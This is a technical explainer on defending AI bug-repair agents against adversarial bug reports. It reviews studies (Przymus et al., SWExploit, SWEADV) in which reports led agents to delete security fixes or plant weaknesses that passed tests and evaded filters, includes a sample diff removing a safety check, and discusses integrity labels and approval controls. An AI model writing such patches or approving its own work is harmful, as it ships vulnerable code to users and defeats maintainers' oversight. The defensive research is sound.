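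Agentic Workflows normally doesn't start CI when it opens a pull request, although a project can supply an extra token to trigger it. Since July 2026 it has also been able to push the agent's branch to a fork that the project controls and open the pull request from there. The credential that pushes the code then needs no write access to the main repository, and ordinary pull request workflows run without secrets. This would suit the date library, whose tests need no secrets. It is also useful for agents from other companies because, as Khan notes, GitHub doesn't let them block workflow runs as it does for Copilot.

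### When a fix needs a protected file

Some legitimate repairs have to change a protected file. Suppose the crash comes from a bug in a calendar package that the date library uses, and a newer version of the package fixes it. The agent would then have to change the version number in `pyproject.toml`, the library's dependency manifest. An existing test might also have the wrong expected answer, so a correct fix would fail until someone changed the test.

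Refusing the whole patch is the safest response and the easiest to enforce. But it throws away the agent's work, and an agent given the rule may work around it badly. For example, it might copy the calendar package's code into `src/`, which could pass the check but would give the maintainers another package to look after.

The submission job could instead split the patch and submit only the permitted files. GitHub has an option that leaves chosen files out of a patch. This works well for lock files, which record the exact version of every dependency, because a trusted job can regenerate them. Splitting the patch causes problems when the two parts depend on each other. If the new code in `src/leap.py` calls a function that exists only in the newer calendar package, the code will fail without the change to `pyproject.toml`. The maintainers would also be reviewing a combination of changes that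 the agent never tested.

When a patch touches a protected file, sending the whole patch to a person for review avoids losing part of the repair. GitHub can do this by pushing the branch and opening an issue that asks for a review. The review takes a maintainer's time, and an attacker could waste more of it by repeatedly making the agent change protected files. Pushing the branch also puts the change on a branch before anyone has read it, which was part of the problem in the Copilot case. A safer option would be to save the patch as a file and let the maintainer create the branch after reading it.

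If nearly every repair needs to change the same protected file, the maintainers can exempt it. To exempt `pyproject.toml` in GitHub's settings, for example, they should write `/pyproject.toml`, which covers only the file at the top of the repository. Without the slash, the exemption would also cover files with that name in other directories. If the project has an allowed list, the file must still be on it.

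The date library could refuse any patch that changes workflow definitions, instruction files or ownership rules, because fixing a date calculation should almost never require changing them. It could have a maintainer review changes to manifests and existing tests, and regenerate lock files itself. The agent doesn't need permission to add a regression test (a test that the crash doesn't return), since the script that reproduces the crash can write one from the date in the issue form. Before switching the agent on, the maintainers can use GitHub's preview mode, which shows each requested write without performing it, to see how many legitimate repairs would need human review.

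## Harmful patches that stay within the permitted scope

The date library's path check accepts any small change to the Python files in `src/`. It can't be much stricter, because nobody knows in advance what a correct repair will look like. An attacker can therefore harm the library's users through a bad change to `src/leap.py`, which the agent has permission to propose. They don't need to steal a token or alter a workflow.

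Patch-only access limits a hijacked agent to patches that pass the checks, but the agent can still submit harmful patches that pass. To exclude these, the submission job would need information about how the library should behave, which file names and line counts don't provide.

The attacker gets such a patch by filing an adversarial bug report, which reads like an ordinary complaint. The operator has told the model to fix reported faults, so acting on the complaint appears to follow the operator's instructions. Hidden instructions are easier to defend against because they can be removed. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), the Radware and Technion study described earlier, found 43 attacks among 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. When the researchers replayed the attacks with the HTML comments removed, no model followed them. An adversarial bug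 report may have no hidden text to remove.

### What the attacker can gain

A patch can undo a past security fix. Suppose an old version of the date library built a table of every year up to the one requested, so that a request for the year 50,000,000 used up a server's memory. The maintainers fixed this by refusing years above 9999. The following patch removes the fix:

```diff
--- a/src/leap.py
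+++ b/src/leap.py
@@ -30,4 +30,2 @@
 def year_table(year):
-    if year > 9999:
-        raise ValueError("year out of range")
     return [days_in(y) for y in range(1, year + 1)]
```

The patch changes two lines of one permitted file, so the submission job accepts it. The library's tests will also pass unless one of them uses a very large year.

The crash form, which accepts only a year, a month and a day, doesn't fully prevent this. Somebody could enter the year 50,000,000, and the script that reproduces crashes would get an error and pass its location to the agent. In Python, an error raised on purpose to refuse an input can look much the same as an accidental crash. The memory errors in Yu and colleagues' experiments aren't ambiguous in this way, because no programmer intends them. The date library's script should therefore recognise the errors that the library raises on purpose and reject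 reports that trigger them.

A patch can also add a new weakness alongside a real fix. It might correct the result for 29 February and add a function that lets an outsider run commands. A maintainer who tries the date from the bug report will find that the repair works.

Other patches don't damage the program but waste people's time. An agent might rename variables or rearrange a function to solve a problem that doesn't exist. The project pays for the run, and somebody has to read the patch.

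### The 51 reports given to SWE-agent

The 51 reports that Przymus and colleagues gave SWE-agent covered all three outcomes. The researchers used isolated copies of five Python projects, including Django and Requests. SWE-agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a patch for every report, and 90% served the attacker's aim. A security researcher and a penetration tester examined each patch by hand. The results for each type of attack were as follows.

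| Aim of the report | Reports | Patches that served it | Flagged by the best input filter | Failed the project's tests | Security hint from Copilot's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a past security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Add a weakness | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Attack the CI machine through test code | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Cause a plausible but pointless change | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
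| Make the agent do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 12 | 30 |

The paper's text gives the number of unrelated-task reports as eight in one place, which would make the total 54. Its results table and experiment description both give five, which matches the stated total of 51.

The 90% figure combines harms of very different seriousness. All 13 time-wasting reports succeeded, but success meant only that the agent produced a useless patch. The ten attacks on CI relied on test code, which the date library's path check would refuse, and they would do little damage on a CI machine that holds no secrets. The other 28 reports targeted the program itself, and 23 of them succeeded (82%).

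One bug report concerned a check that Django's developers had added to fix a published vulnerability, CVE-2025-32873. The reporter presented the fix as a fault, and SWE-agent deleted it. GitHub Copilot's automated review described part of the deleted code as unused, and CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, raised no alerts.

#### Filters before the repair

Przymus and colleagues tried ten filter configurations on the reports. The best was o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, prompted to look for anything suspicious. It flagged 24 of the 51 (47%). Classifiers built to detect unsafe or manipulative text did much worse. The Prompt Guard models together flagged three reports, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five, and Llama Guard flagged none. Most of these reports contain nothing such a classifier would detect as an attack, because asking a developer to remove a check isn't offensive and doesn't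 resemble a jailbreak.

The researchers also ran their filters on 100 existing issues from the Requests project, and the best filter wrongly flagged three. At those rates, a project that receives 1,000 honest reports and one hostile report would have to review about 30 false alarms, and the filter would have slightly less than a 50% chance of flagging the hostile one. A version of the same filter that had to answer in a fixed format raised one false alarm but flagged only 18 hostile reports.

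#### Checks after the repair

CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches. Copilot's review gave some hint of a security problem for 30 of them, which the paper rounds down to 58%. Counting any hint as detection is generous, because a reviewer still has to read the hint, take it seriously and reject the patch. Copilot's high-confidence comments included a security warning for only one patch. For 17 patches, a hint appeared among the low-confidence comments, which GitHub hides until someone opens them.

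If every hint led to a rejection, the best filter and Copilot together would have stopped 35 of the 51 attacks, but only 9 of the 14 attempts to undo a security fix. Using all the filters at once raises the total to 37 but also causes more false alarms.

Przymus and colleagues estimate that each hostile report cost about $0.0003 to generate and about $0.003 to check with the best filter, while an attempted repair cost $0.87 on average. A project that ran its agent on every report could therefore spend about $2,900 on repairs for each dollar the attacker spent. For the time-wasting attacks, a spending cap and a daily limit on runs are probably more useful than better detection, because maintainers then know the most they can lose, even if an attacker uses up the day's allowance.

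### SWExploit and the patches that fix the fault

A patch that undoes a security fix gives a reviewer at least one reason for suspicion, because it deletes a check. A harmful patch may be easier to get past a reviewer if it also solves a real problem. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, using a system called SWExploit. They used SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real faults from Python projects with tests that determine whether a repair works. They ran three repair agents on several models, for 12 combinations in total.

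The highest result was 0.91, for a small agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, meaning that 91% of the patches that fixed the fault also contained a weakness. This combination fixed only 11% of the faults, so about 10% of the reports led to a patch that was both correct and vulnerable. SWE-agent on Claude Sonnet 4 had a slightly lower result, 0.87, but fixed 45% of the faults, so about 39% of the reports led to a correct but vulnerable patch. The more capable combination is therefore much more useful to an attacker.

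Chen and colleagues counted a patch as vulnerable if a static analyser recognised the weakness and other code called the function that contained it. In a stricter test, they ran the patched code to try to trigger the weakness, and found that between 10% and 73% of the correct patches were exploitable, depending on the combination. They treat these figures as a lower bound because they tried only a limited set of inputs.

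The SWExploit study also adapted the method of Przymus and colleagues to the same faults, and no more than 7% of the resulting correct patches were vulnerable. The 90% success rate in Przymus and colleagues' own study isn't directly comparable, because they didn't require a patch to repair a genuine fault as well, and many of their reports had aims that SWExploit's measure doesn't count, such as removing a check.

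### SWEADV

*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test called SWEADV. It contains 750 hostile reports, five for each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another selection from the same family of benchmarks. Each report describes the original fault but is also designed to make the agent introduce one of five weaknesses: running an outsider's commands, loading untrusted data unsafely, writing to files outside the intended directory, using up computing resources, or protecting data with a weak hash function. Every model receives the same reports, whereas SWExploit adapts its reports to the agent under attack.

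#### Three rates and a small example

For N hostile reports, Trad and colleagues count three sets of patches. F is the number that pass the functional tests, I is the number that contain the intended weakness in code that can run, and S is the number that do both. They then calculate:

- fix rate = F/N
- injection success rate = I/N
- attack success rate = S/N

Suppose someone sends the date library's agent 20 hostile reports. Thirteen of the patches pass the tests, for a fix rate of 65%. Fifteen contain the weakness, for an injection success rate of 75%. Ten do both, for an attack success rate of 50%. Five patches contain the weakness but fail the tests, so CI would reject them. Three are sound repairs, and the remaining two neither fix the fault nor contain the weakness.

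SWExploit's main figure corresponds to S/F, the share of test-passing patches that are harmful. In this example, S/F is 10/13, or 77%, while S/N, the attacker's chance of success with one report, is only 50%. S/F is more useful to a maintainer who has a test-passing patch from a hostile report and must judge the risk of accepting it.

#### The results

Trad and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent, a small relative of SWE-agent, on three models. The last column here is calculated from their figures.

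| Model | Fix rate (F/N) | Injection success rate (I/N) | Attack success rate (S/N) | Vulnerable share of test-passing patches (S/F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 82.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-R | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% | 75.7% |

The attack success rates average 51.7%. For each model, the share of test-passing patches that contained the weakness (S/F) was within about one percentage point of the share among all patches (I/N). In this experiment, passing the tests was therefore almost no evidence that a patch was safe.

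A drop in repair quality wouldn't reveal the attack either. MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R fixed slightly fewer faults with the hostile reports than with the original ones, but GPT-5-Mini fixed more, at 63.5% against 55.3%. Trad and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in the hostile reports helped it find the fault.

Some weaknesses were easier to introduce than others. The highest attack success rate for a single model and weakness was 64.0%, for weak hashing with MiniMax-M2.5. Writing outside the intended directory succeeded in only 40.0% of attempts with DeepSeek-R, possibly because such changes are more likely to disturb the tests.

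#### How they validated the attacks

Trad and colleagues used two ordinary programs, rather than a language model, to decide whether an attack had worked. The first checked that each patch contained the intended weakness and connected it to the repaired code, so an unused function didn't count. The second ran the patched code in a container, supplied a trigger and looked for a harmless sign that the weakness had activated. The researchers also read a sample of the patches. These checks provide stronger evidence than a static analyser's warning, though their rules might still misjudge an unusual patch.

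The selection of reports pushes the rates up. While building the benchmark, the researchers tried each report on another agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept only those that led it to add the weakness. Reports that had worked on one model were presumably more likely to work on others. On the other hand, the researchers gave each tested model each report only once, and a real attacker could submit several versions.

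The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.5, but only on the 206 reports that had succeeded against all three other models. In 85.4% of these cases, or about 176, it produced a patch that passed the tests but contained the weakness. This rate can't be compared with the 51.7% average, because they had picked out the most effective reports. But even if Opus 4.5 had resisted all the other 544 reports, about 23% of the full set would have succeeded.

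The same model was the hardest to attack in the prize competition described earlier. The tests differ in many ways, but the gap in results suggests that training a model to resist injected instructions does little against a request that looks like part of its job. Trad and colleagues also suggest that better coding models may be easier to mislead because they follow instructions more faithfully. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they tested Opus 4.5 only on reports that had already misled the other models.

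### Detecting the reports and patches

Trad and colleagues tried to detect the attacks before and after the repair. Before the repair, a model acting as a judge read the report. After the repair, static analysers scanned the patch, and a judge read the patch and the analysers' findings. In the last arrangement, the judge also read the report.

| Detector | What it examined | Average accuracy | Average F1 score |
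|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Report | 62.3% | 70.9% |
| Static analysis | Patch | 39.4% | 37.0% |
| Model judge | Patch and static-analysis findings | 55.4% | 61.8% |
| Model judge | Report, patch and static-analysis findings | 65.9% | 72.4% |

Accuracy is the share of all cases, hostile and benign, that a detector classified correctly. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of hostile cases that the detector found. Neither is the share of attacks caught, and the paper doesn't state how many benign cases each test contained. If the judges saw all 750 hostile reports and the 150 originals, for example, a useless detector that called every report hostile would have an accuracy of 83.3%, higher than any average in the table.

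Trad and colleagues found that the static analyser Semgrep flagged between 31.6% and 39.6% of the patches that passed the tests and contained the weakness, depending on the repair model. Bandit, another static analyser, flagged between 10.4% and 13.2%. Semgrep did best on command execution and unsafe data loading, where the dangerous function is usually easy to recognise. It did worse on file paths and resource use, where the danger depends on how the program uses a value.

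The judges' average accuracy was 62.3% when the prompt listed warning signs and 44.5% when it was only a short request to classify a report. The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to sort the reasons given in 600 cases where the combined detector had missed an attack, and checked a sample of its labels. In 359 cases, the judge had classified the harmful code as part of an ordinary repair or feature. In another 161, it had looked for an open statement of malicious intent, which a competent attacker would leave out.

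Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best judge in the combined arrangement, with 75.8% accuracy on SWEADV. The same arrangement reached 98.1% on reports from the earlier SWExploit attack, some of which Trad and colleagues had reconstructed. A project that tested its detector only on SWExploit would have overestimated how well it worked against SWEADV.

Chen and colleagues had also found detection difficult. Their model judge reached an F1 score of at most 0.68. A filter for unnatural text did worse than guessing, and a classifier for harmful content had an F1 score of zero. A project can still use a judge to choose patches for closer review, but it shouldn't merge a patch just because the judge didn't flag it.

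### Applying the results to real projects

In all three studies, researchers wrote or generated the reports and chose the weaknesses in advance. SWEADV's weaknesses come from templates, which makes them easy to verify but may make them more conspicuous than a patient attacker's. An attacker who knows a project well might get the agent to change one comparison in a way that no template covers. The faults all come from Python projects, and none of the studies tested the newer models, such as Opus 5, that did best on the injection benchmarks described earlier.

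No maintainer decided whether to merge these patches, so the success rates don't measure how often harmful code would reach users. The two experts in Przymus and colleagues' study thought a developer who looked closely would reject most of the hostile reports. The attacks on CI were fairly obvious to someone thinking about security, but the attempts to undo a fix and the pointless changes were harder to recognise.

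Developers don't always think about security when they fix ordinary bugs. *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022) examined bug fixes that had accidentally introduced vulnerabilities, and found that commenters had raised security concerns in only five of the bug reports. Those fixes were made before repair agents were common. A hostile report also directs the reviewer's attention to the fault that the patch is supposed to fix.

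### Tests for past security fixes

A project can keep a test for every vulnerability it has fixed and reject any patch that causes one of these tests to fail. For the date library, the test would request a table for the year 50,000,000 and pass only if the library refuses. The path check already prevents the agent from changing the tests.

The experiment by Przymus and colleagues partly tested this remedy, using the projects' existing tests. Seven of the 14 patches in the security-fix group failed the test suite. Three more caused new failures, but no more than the project tolerates to allow for unreliable tests. A project with dependable tests and no such allowance would have stopped all ten. The other four patches caused no new failures. *DeepDiff* (2026), which presents a tool for checking security patches, notes that existing tests may never run the code that a patch changes.

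Nobody in these studies wrote a dedicated set of tests for past fixes and then attacked it with hostile reports. Such tests are feasible, because researchers already use them to score repairs of known vulnerabilities. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) replays each vulnerability-triggering input ten times, since some faults appear only occasionally, and also runs the original developers' test for their fix. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) provides 116 repair tasks with several variants of the security test for each vulnerability.

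Variants would help the date library too. If its only test used the year 50,000,000, a patch that raised the limit from 9999 to 40,000,000 would pass, although a table that large could still exhaust a server's memory. A second test with the year 10,000 would catch the change.

The main drawback is the work of writing the tests, especially for old fixes that nobody documented well. An addition that takes less work would be to record which lines each security fix introduced and send any patch that changes them to a maintainer. Przymus and colleagues propose a similar rule, which they didn't test, that an agent should never revert the fix for a published vulnerability. They suggest enforcing it through the agent's prompt or by checking the finished patch. Checking the patch is safer, because a hostile report could lead the agent to ignore an instruction in its prompt. But a patch could make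 a security check ineffective without changing its lines, for example by returning a result before the check runs, so the tests would still be necessary.

These measures don't help against a new weakness, because nobody has written a test for it.

### A second patch without the reporter's solution

People who report bugs often suggest a fix, and an attacker can use the suggestion to ask for harmful code. A project could have a second agent write a patch from the failing input alone, then compare it with the repair agent's patch. If the repair agent's patch adds a function that runs commands and the second patch fixes the same fault without one, a maintainer has a specific reason to question the function.

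This remedy is only a proposal. In the closest experiment, Chen and colleagues had a model rephrase each report before the repair agent read it. The share of correct patches that were vulnerable fell from 0.80 to 0.76 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 0.74 to 0.73 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rephrasing changes the wording but keeps the request, so these small drops are weak evidence of how an agent that never receives the request would perform. PATCHAGENT, described earlier, repaired most of the memory errors it was given from a crash report alone, so a second patch is often possible for such faults.

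The comparison would still be difficult. One agent might move the date library's result to 1 March, as in the earlier patch, and another might choose 28 February. Both are reasonable, so a difference in behaviour doesn't prove that either patch is malicious. Comparing the functions each patch calls and the files it opens would be more useful, because these should be nearly the same for two legitimate repairs of a date calculation.

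The second agent must also be independent of the attacker's text. If a model extracts the failing input from the report, it may also copy the attacker's suggestion. The date library's form avoids this because it accepts only three numbers. But a second patch wouldn't protect the limit on years, because both agents would see the same deliberate error and might remove the check that caused it. A second repair also roughly doubles the cost of a run, so projects might use it only when a patch adds something unusual.

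### Limits on new calls and untested code

A date library has no obvious reason to start other programs, open network connections or delete files. Its maintainers could reject any patch that adds a call to a function that does these things, or an import from outside a short list. Semgrep and Bandit search for known dangerous patterns, so their results on SWEADV are a rough test of this approach. Both missed most of the vulnerable patches. A rule written for one small library could be much stricter than a general-purpose scanner because it wouldn't have to allow for programs that need these functions, though none of these studies measured how much that would help.

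Names in the code can also mislead, since a harmless-looking function may call a dangerous one. A tool can avoid this problem by observing what the program does when it runs. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes such a tool, called Lily. It runs the old and new versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and records the system calls each version makes. System calls are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start a program.

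Let P_old(x) and P_new(x) be the sets of types of system call that the two versions make on input x, and let T be the collection of such sets that the new version produces on inputs saved from earlier runs. Lily flags x when both of these conditions hold:

- P_new(x) ∉ T
- P_old(x) ≠ P_new(x)

The first condition means the behaviour is unusual for the new version, and the second means the change introduced it. If the date library opened a network connection only for one particular date, Lily would flag that date, provided the fuzzer tried it. Lily then points reviewers to the changed lines that are probably responsible.

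Kokkonis and colleagues ran Lily for ten minutes at a time on 13 changes containing backdoors, some from real incidents, and on 432 safe changes. On average, Lily detected 90% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 0.2% of the safe changes. When they compared whole releases instead of single changes, it detected 83% and raised false alarms on 4.3%. These are good results for an automatic check, but the set of backdoors is small and none came from a repair agent.

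Lily would also miss several of the outcomes described here. It checks for suspicious behaviour that a change adds, but a patch that undoes a security fix mostly removes something. Weak hashing and calculations that never finish needn't make any new kind of system call. Removing the limit on years might cause the library to request more memory, but wouldn't necessarily add a new type of request.

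In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the harmful code ran only on particular inputs, so ordinary tests passed without running it. They suggest requiring tests to exercise the new branches in a patch, but they didn't try this as a defence. The date library could easily enforce this requirement with a tool that records which lines run during testing. The repair for 29 February adds two lines, and the regression test from the crash script runs both. If the agent adds another branch that no test runs, the submission job can reject the patch or ask a maintainer to write a test for it. This requirement would sometimes delay legitimate repairs that handle more cases than the bug report mentioned. It also wouldn't stop harmful code that runs every time, such as a weaker hash function, because a test can run a line without checking that it is secure.

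## Withholding approval, merging and release

Tests and scanners miss some harmful patches, so someone has to decide whether the project should trust each patch. If the repair agent can approve its own patches, an attacker who hijacks it can get a patch into the date library without stealing a credential or touching a protected file.

### What endorsement means

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. A maintainer does this when merging a patch that an agent wrote from a stranger's report. Merging doesn't reduce the stranger's influence on the patch, but the project then treats the patch as its own code, other programmers install it, and other agents read it at GitHub's highest integrity level.

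Endorsement is an exception to the usual rule for combining information of different levels, which goes back to Biba's integrity model of 1977. Lecture slides from Purdue University set out several versions of the model. In the low-water-mark audit policy, i(s) is the level of a subject (a person or program that acts), i(o) is the level of an object (such as a file or a message), and the levels change as follows:

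- After s reads o, i(s) becomes min(i(s), i(o)).
- After s modifies o, i(o) becomes min(i(s), i(o)).

Whatever a subject writes is therefore no more trusted than the least trusted thing it has read. Another version keeps the first rule but forbids a subject from modifying anything more trusted than itself. This suits a project's main branch better, because lowering the trust label on damaged code doesn't repair it.

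Recent systems for language-model agents also take the minimum when they combine trust labels. *APPA* (2026) describes one that does this and checks the labels before each tool call. A tool can require a minimum level of trust, or a decision by a designated authority, before it runs.

A project that never let untrusted information affect trusted information could not accept outside contributions. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that most real systems need exceptions to this rule, but that each exception weakens the guarantee the rule provides. It therefore matters who may make an exception and what it covers.

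### The labels on one repair

Leaving aside blocked accounts, GitHub's integrity levels from lowest to highest are none, unapproved, approved and merged. Suppose the date library's agent starts at merged and works from the original report of the 29 February crash.

| What the agent does | Level of the item | Agent's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reads `leap.py` on the main branch | merged | merged |
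| Reads a maintainer's reply confirming the crash | approved | approved |
| Reads the stranger's report | none | none |
| Writes a patch | none | none |
| Writes an approval of the patch | none | none |

If the main branch accepts a patch only with an approval at the level "approved" or higher, the agent's approval can't count:

i(approval) ≤ i(agent) ≤ i(report) = none < approved.

Even if the approval is a single click that copies nothing from the report, the agent decided to click after reading the report, so the stranger may have influenced the decision. A system that tracks only copied text would miss this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of programs that use language models, makes the related argument that guarantees that ignore how data affects a program's choices are weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in a prompt.

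Having a second agent review the patch doesn't solve the problem. That agent starts at a high level, but its level also drops to none once it reads the patch.

The crash form described earlier is a less clear case. The script that handles the form can confirm that the stranger's date contains no instructions, which justifies raising the date's level for that purpose. The patch still needs an independent decision, because the script can't establish that the library is wrong to reject the date.

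### Why a person may approve

If the low-water-mark rule applied to people, it would disqualify every maintainer who had read the patch. Biba's model also includes the ring policy, under which a subject can read anything without losing its integrity level. According to Purdue's slides, this policy relies on subjects to process their inputs correctly.

A project that lets maintainers, but not agents, approve patches in effect applies the ring policy to maintainers and the low-water mark to agents. This is a judgement about whom to trust, not a result of the mathematics. It seems reasonable for now, because a hostile patch can mislead a maintainer, but text in it can't easily replace the maintainer's intentions with the attacker's.

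The submission job's path check gets a similar exemption. The check reads a hostile patch and the project trusts its result, but the result covers only which files the patch changes. Passing the check doesn't show whether the new code is safe.

A person's approval should be narrow too. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a system for protecting agents' long-term memory, treats a user's confirmation as an endorsement of one exact value for one tool. For a repair, an approval would likewise cover only the commit the reviewer read, and the project should require a new approval if the agent pushes another. PerMIT's guarantee doesn't cover later combinations of confirmed values, and separately approved patches could also be harmful in combination. One patch could add an unused function that runs commands, and another could call it.

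Cecchetti and colleagues add the condition that nobody should endorse information that its supposed provider could not have seen. Their example is a password checker that treats its input as a guess from the user. Faulty code could pass in the stored password itself, and the check would succeed for someone who didn't know it. Similarly, if a repair agent has read a private repository, its patch may look like a response to a stranger's report but contain private text that the stranger could never have supplied. The date library's agent reads only public material, so its patches meet the condition.

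### Separation of duty

In 1987, Clark and Wilson argued that commercial systems depend heavily on separation of duty, which stops one person from carrying out every part of a sensitive transaction. For example, a clerk may prepare payments and issue cheques, but may not issue a cheque for a payment they prepared.

A project needs both separation of duty and the integrity rule, because each forbids some approvals that the other allows. Both prevent a repair agent from approving its own patch. Separation of duty would let a second agent approve the patch, since a different party wrote it, but the integrity rule forbids this because both agents have read untrusted text. The integrity rule would let a trusted maintainer approve their own change, which separation of duty forbids.

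*Agentic AI Framework for Web Vulnerability Detection, Mitigation and Patching* (Liu and Xie, 2026) describes a system that divides a repair among agents. Separate stages write and verify each patch, partly to reduce the risk of an agent validating its own conclusions. The system repaired 78 of 230 vulnerabilities, compared with 73 for a single agent using the same model, and it used more tokens. Liu and Xie call the improvement modest. The experiment had no attacker, so it doesn't show whether a verifying agent would resist text that had already misled the agent that wrote the patch.

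### The acts that endorse

Approving and merging are the obvious endorsements, but people and programs also rely on several other acts as signs that something is trustworthy.

| Act | What others then assume | How the date library can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a pull request | Someone else checked the code | Let agents post comments only |
| Merging | The project accepts the code | Don't give the agent a merge tool |
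| Enabling automatic merging | The remaining checks are sufficient | Let only maintainers turn it on |
| Marking a draft as ready | The work is complete | Keep the agent's pull requests as drafts |
| Resolving a review thread | The author dealt with the objection | Let the reviewer resolve it |
| Adding an approval label | A maintainer vetted the report | Don't let the agent add that label |
| Dismissing a security alert | The warning doesn't matter | Give the agent no permission to change alerts |
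| Closing a report as fixed | The fault is gone | Have a maintainer close it |
| Weakening a test | The code meets the old standard | Keep tests out of the agent's patches |
| Signing or publishing a release | The maintainers stand behind it | Use a separate job that waits for a person |

Automatic merging is easy to underestimate because turning it on changes no code. Once it is on, the platform merges the pull request as soon as it meets the project's requirements. A maintainer might approve a patch expecting a colleague to review it too, but the patch could enter the main branch immediately.

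By default, an agent can also influence whether a report stays open. GitHub adds a line to the description of an agent's pull request saying that it fixes the issue that started the run, unless the description already has one. When a maintainer merges the pull request, GitHub closes the issue. If the patch fixed only part of the fault, the rest is no longer listed as an open problem. Projects can turn this off.

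An agent also doesn't need permission to dismiss security alerts, because the project can run the scanner again after the agent fixes a weakness. A clean scan is still weak evidence, because scanners miss many weaknesses.

GitHub's staged outputs sign an agent's commits by default. The signature helps show where a commit came from, but it can also give the false impression that someone has read the commit.

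GitHub's integrity filter can raise the trust level of content without a maintainer's endorsement. According to GitHub Next, the filter's built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot and Dependabot. If Copilot summarises a stranger's issue, the summary therefore counts as approved, whereas the low-water-mark rule would leave its integrity level at "none". GitHub is more cautious when deciding whether to run workflows on Copilot's changes, where it treats Copilot like an outside contributor.

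### GitHub's controls on approval

GitHub first restricted automated approvals because human users could write a workflow that approved their own pull requests to avoid a colleague's review. In January, GitHub (2022) introduced a setting that controls whether workflows can approve pull requests. Workflow approvals still counted by default so that existing workflows would keep working. In May, GitHub (2022) extended the setting to also control whether workflows can create pull requests.

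The setting lets workflows both create and approve pull requests, but patch-only access needs a workflow that creates them and never approves them. If the date library's maintainers turn the setting on, any workflow in the repository with the right token permissions may be able to approve pull requests, so they have to make sure that none does. If they leave it off, the submission job may fail to open a pull request. By default, it then opens an issue with a link to the branch, and a maintainer can create the pull request by hand. The maintainers could instead give the submission job a separate token, but that needs the same care because the token may also be able to approve other accounts' pull requests.

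Required reviews prevent a merge until enough people with the right access have approved. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but it's less clear who the author is when an agent writes the code. If a developer asks Copilot for a change, the developer can approve the result, but GitHub doesn't count that approval towards the required number. Otherwise, one person could get code into a protected branch by having Copilot write it. When an automation starts Copilot on a schedule or after an event, GitHub attributes the pull request to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve it.

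These rules apply to Copilot. Another company's agent may open pull requests from its own bot account, and the maintainer who started the agent may then be able to supply the only required approval. The date library's maintainers could agree that whoever labels an issue "ready for repair" doesn't approve the resulting patch. A project with one maintainer can't follow that agreement, but it can require the maintainer to read each patch, which satisfies the integrity rule but not separation of duty.

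A project can name owners for certain files and require one of them to approve any change to those files. If the date library names its human maintainers as the owners of `src/`, an approval from a bot isn't enough to merge a patch to `src/leap.py`. GitHub's staged outputs block changes to the ownership file by default, so the agent can't remove this protection in the same patch.

### Staged outputs that approve and merge

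Maintainers using GitHub Agentic Workflows can let an agent approve and merge changes by declaring staged outputs for those actions. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, explains that the runtime blocks undeclared outputs before they reach GitHub's API. The simplest way to withhold these powers is therefore not to declare those outputs. GitHub also allows custom jobs and direct write permissions, but describes them as separate trust boundaries, so maintainers have to check each one.

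The output for submitting a review can approve a pull request, request changes or only comment. Maintainers can restrict it to some of these actions, and GitHub recommends allowing only comments by default, so that an agent's review informs people without approving or blocking a change.

The merge output is experimental and has much stricter rules. According to GitHub's specification of 1 October 2026, the merge output rejects drafts and pull requests with conflicts. It checks the required tests, the review decision, any unresolved review threads and any limits the maintainers set on labels and source branches. It cannot merge into the default branch or any protected branch. The target must be a branch that already has its own open pull request, such as a release branch waiting to be merged into the main branch.

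The date library's agent therefore could not use this output to merge a patch directly into the main branch. It could merge several patches into an intermediate branch, and a maintainer would then review them together. This means fewer but larger reviews, in which a harmful line is easier to miss.

An agent with several of these outputs could itself meet some of the conditions for merging. The specification lets an agent resolve up to ten review threads per run by default, and another output marks a draft as ready. An agent with both outputs, plus the power to approve and merge, might clear a reviewer's objection and then merge. GitHub can also make one output wait until it has published another, such as a review. This confirms that the review exists, but not that anyone independent wrote it.

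Merging a pull request into an intermediate branch may also raise the integrity level of its title and description. GitHub Next lists merged pull requests at the highest level but doesn't say which branch they must have been merged into, although elsewhere it refers to merging into main. If any merge counts, an agent could merge its own pull request and raise the text it wrote to a level that other agents trust fully. GitHub should clarify which merges count before the output leaves its experimental stage.

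### Approvals that aren't independent

A platform can check that different accounts wrote and approved a patch, but not that the approval was independent. Suppose the date library's repair agent opens pull requests from one bot account, and a review agent approves them from another. If the project counts each account as a separate party, the patch formally has two-party review. But the attacker's text also reaches the review agent through the patch, its description and its comments.

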